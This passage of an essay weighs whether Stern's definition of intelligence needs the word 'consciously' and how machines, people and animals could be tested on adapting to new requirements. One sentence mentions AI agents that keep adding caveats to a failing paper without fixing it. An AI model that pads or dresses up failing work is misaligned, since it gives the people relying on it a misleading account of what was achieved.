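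### Whether "consciously" matters

Stern's definition requires conscious adjustment, and nobody knows how to check for this in a machine. Asking a language model whether it is aware, as testers ask people, doesn't help much. Its training text contains many people's descriptions of their own awareness, so it would probably answer fluently whether or not it was aware.

Without the word "consciously", Stern's definition still excludes reflexes, which involve no thinking, and fixed habits, which fail when the requirements are new. A tester can change the requirements so that the practised response no longer works, and see whether the system finds one that does. Agents that keep adding caveats to a failing paper do badly on this criterion, and so do Fabre's first wasps. The tester also has to count the attempts, because blind trial and error will eventually succeed. With attempts counted, the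 criterion can be used for people, animals and machines.

Goldfeder and colleagues would accept this, because they set subjective experience aside as offering "no falsifiable test for engineering progress". Feser would not, because he thinks behaviour can never distinguish intelligence from an imitation of it. Pothos and Widdows would also object. They count self-awareness among the things essential to the greatest human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, along with invention, complex inference and having a body, and they think chatbots appear to lack it. But Stern's definition has to cover a clerk with a new tariff as well as a composer, and it is far from obvious that the clerk's success depends on self-awareness. Stern would probably have wanted to keep the word, although his own quotient recorded only whether the child's answers were right.
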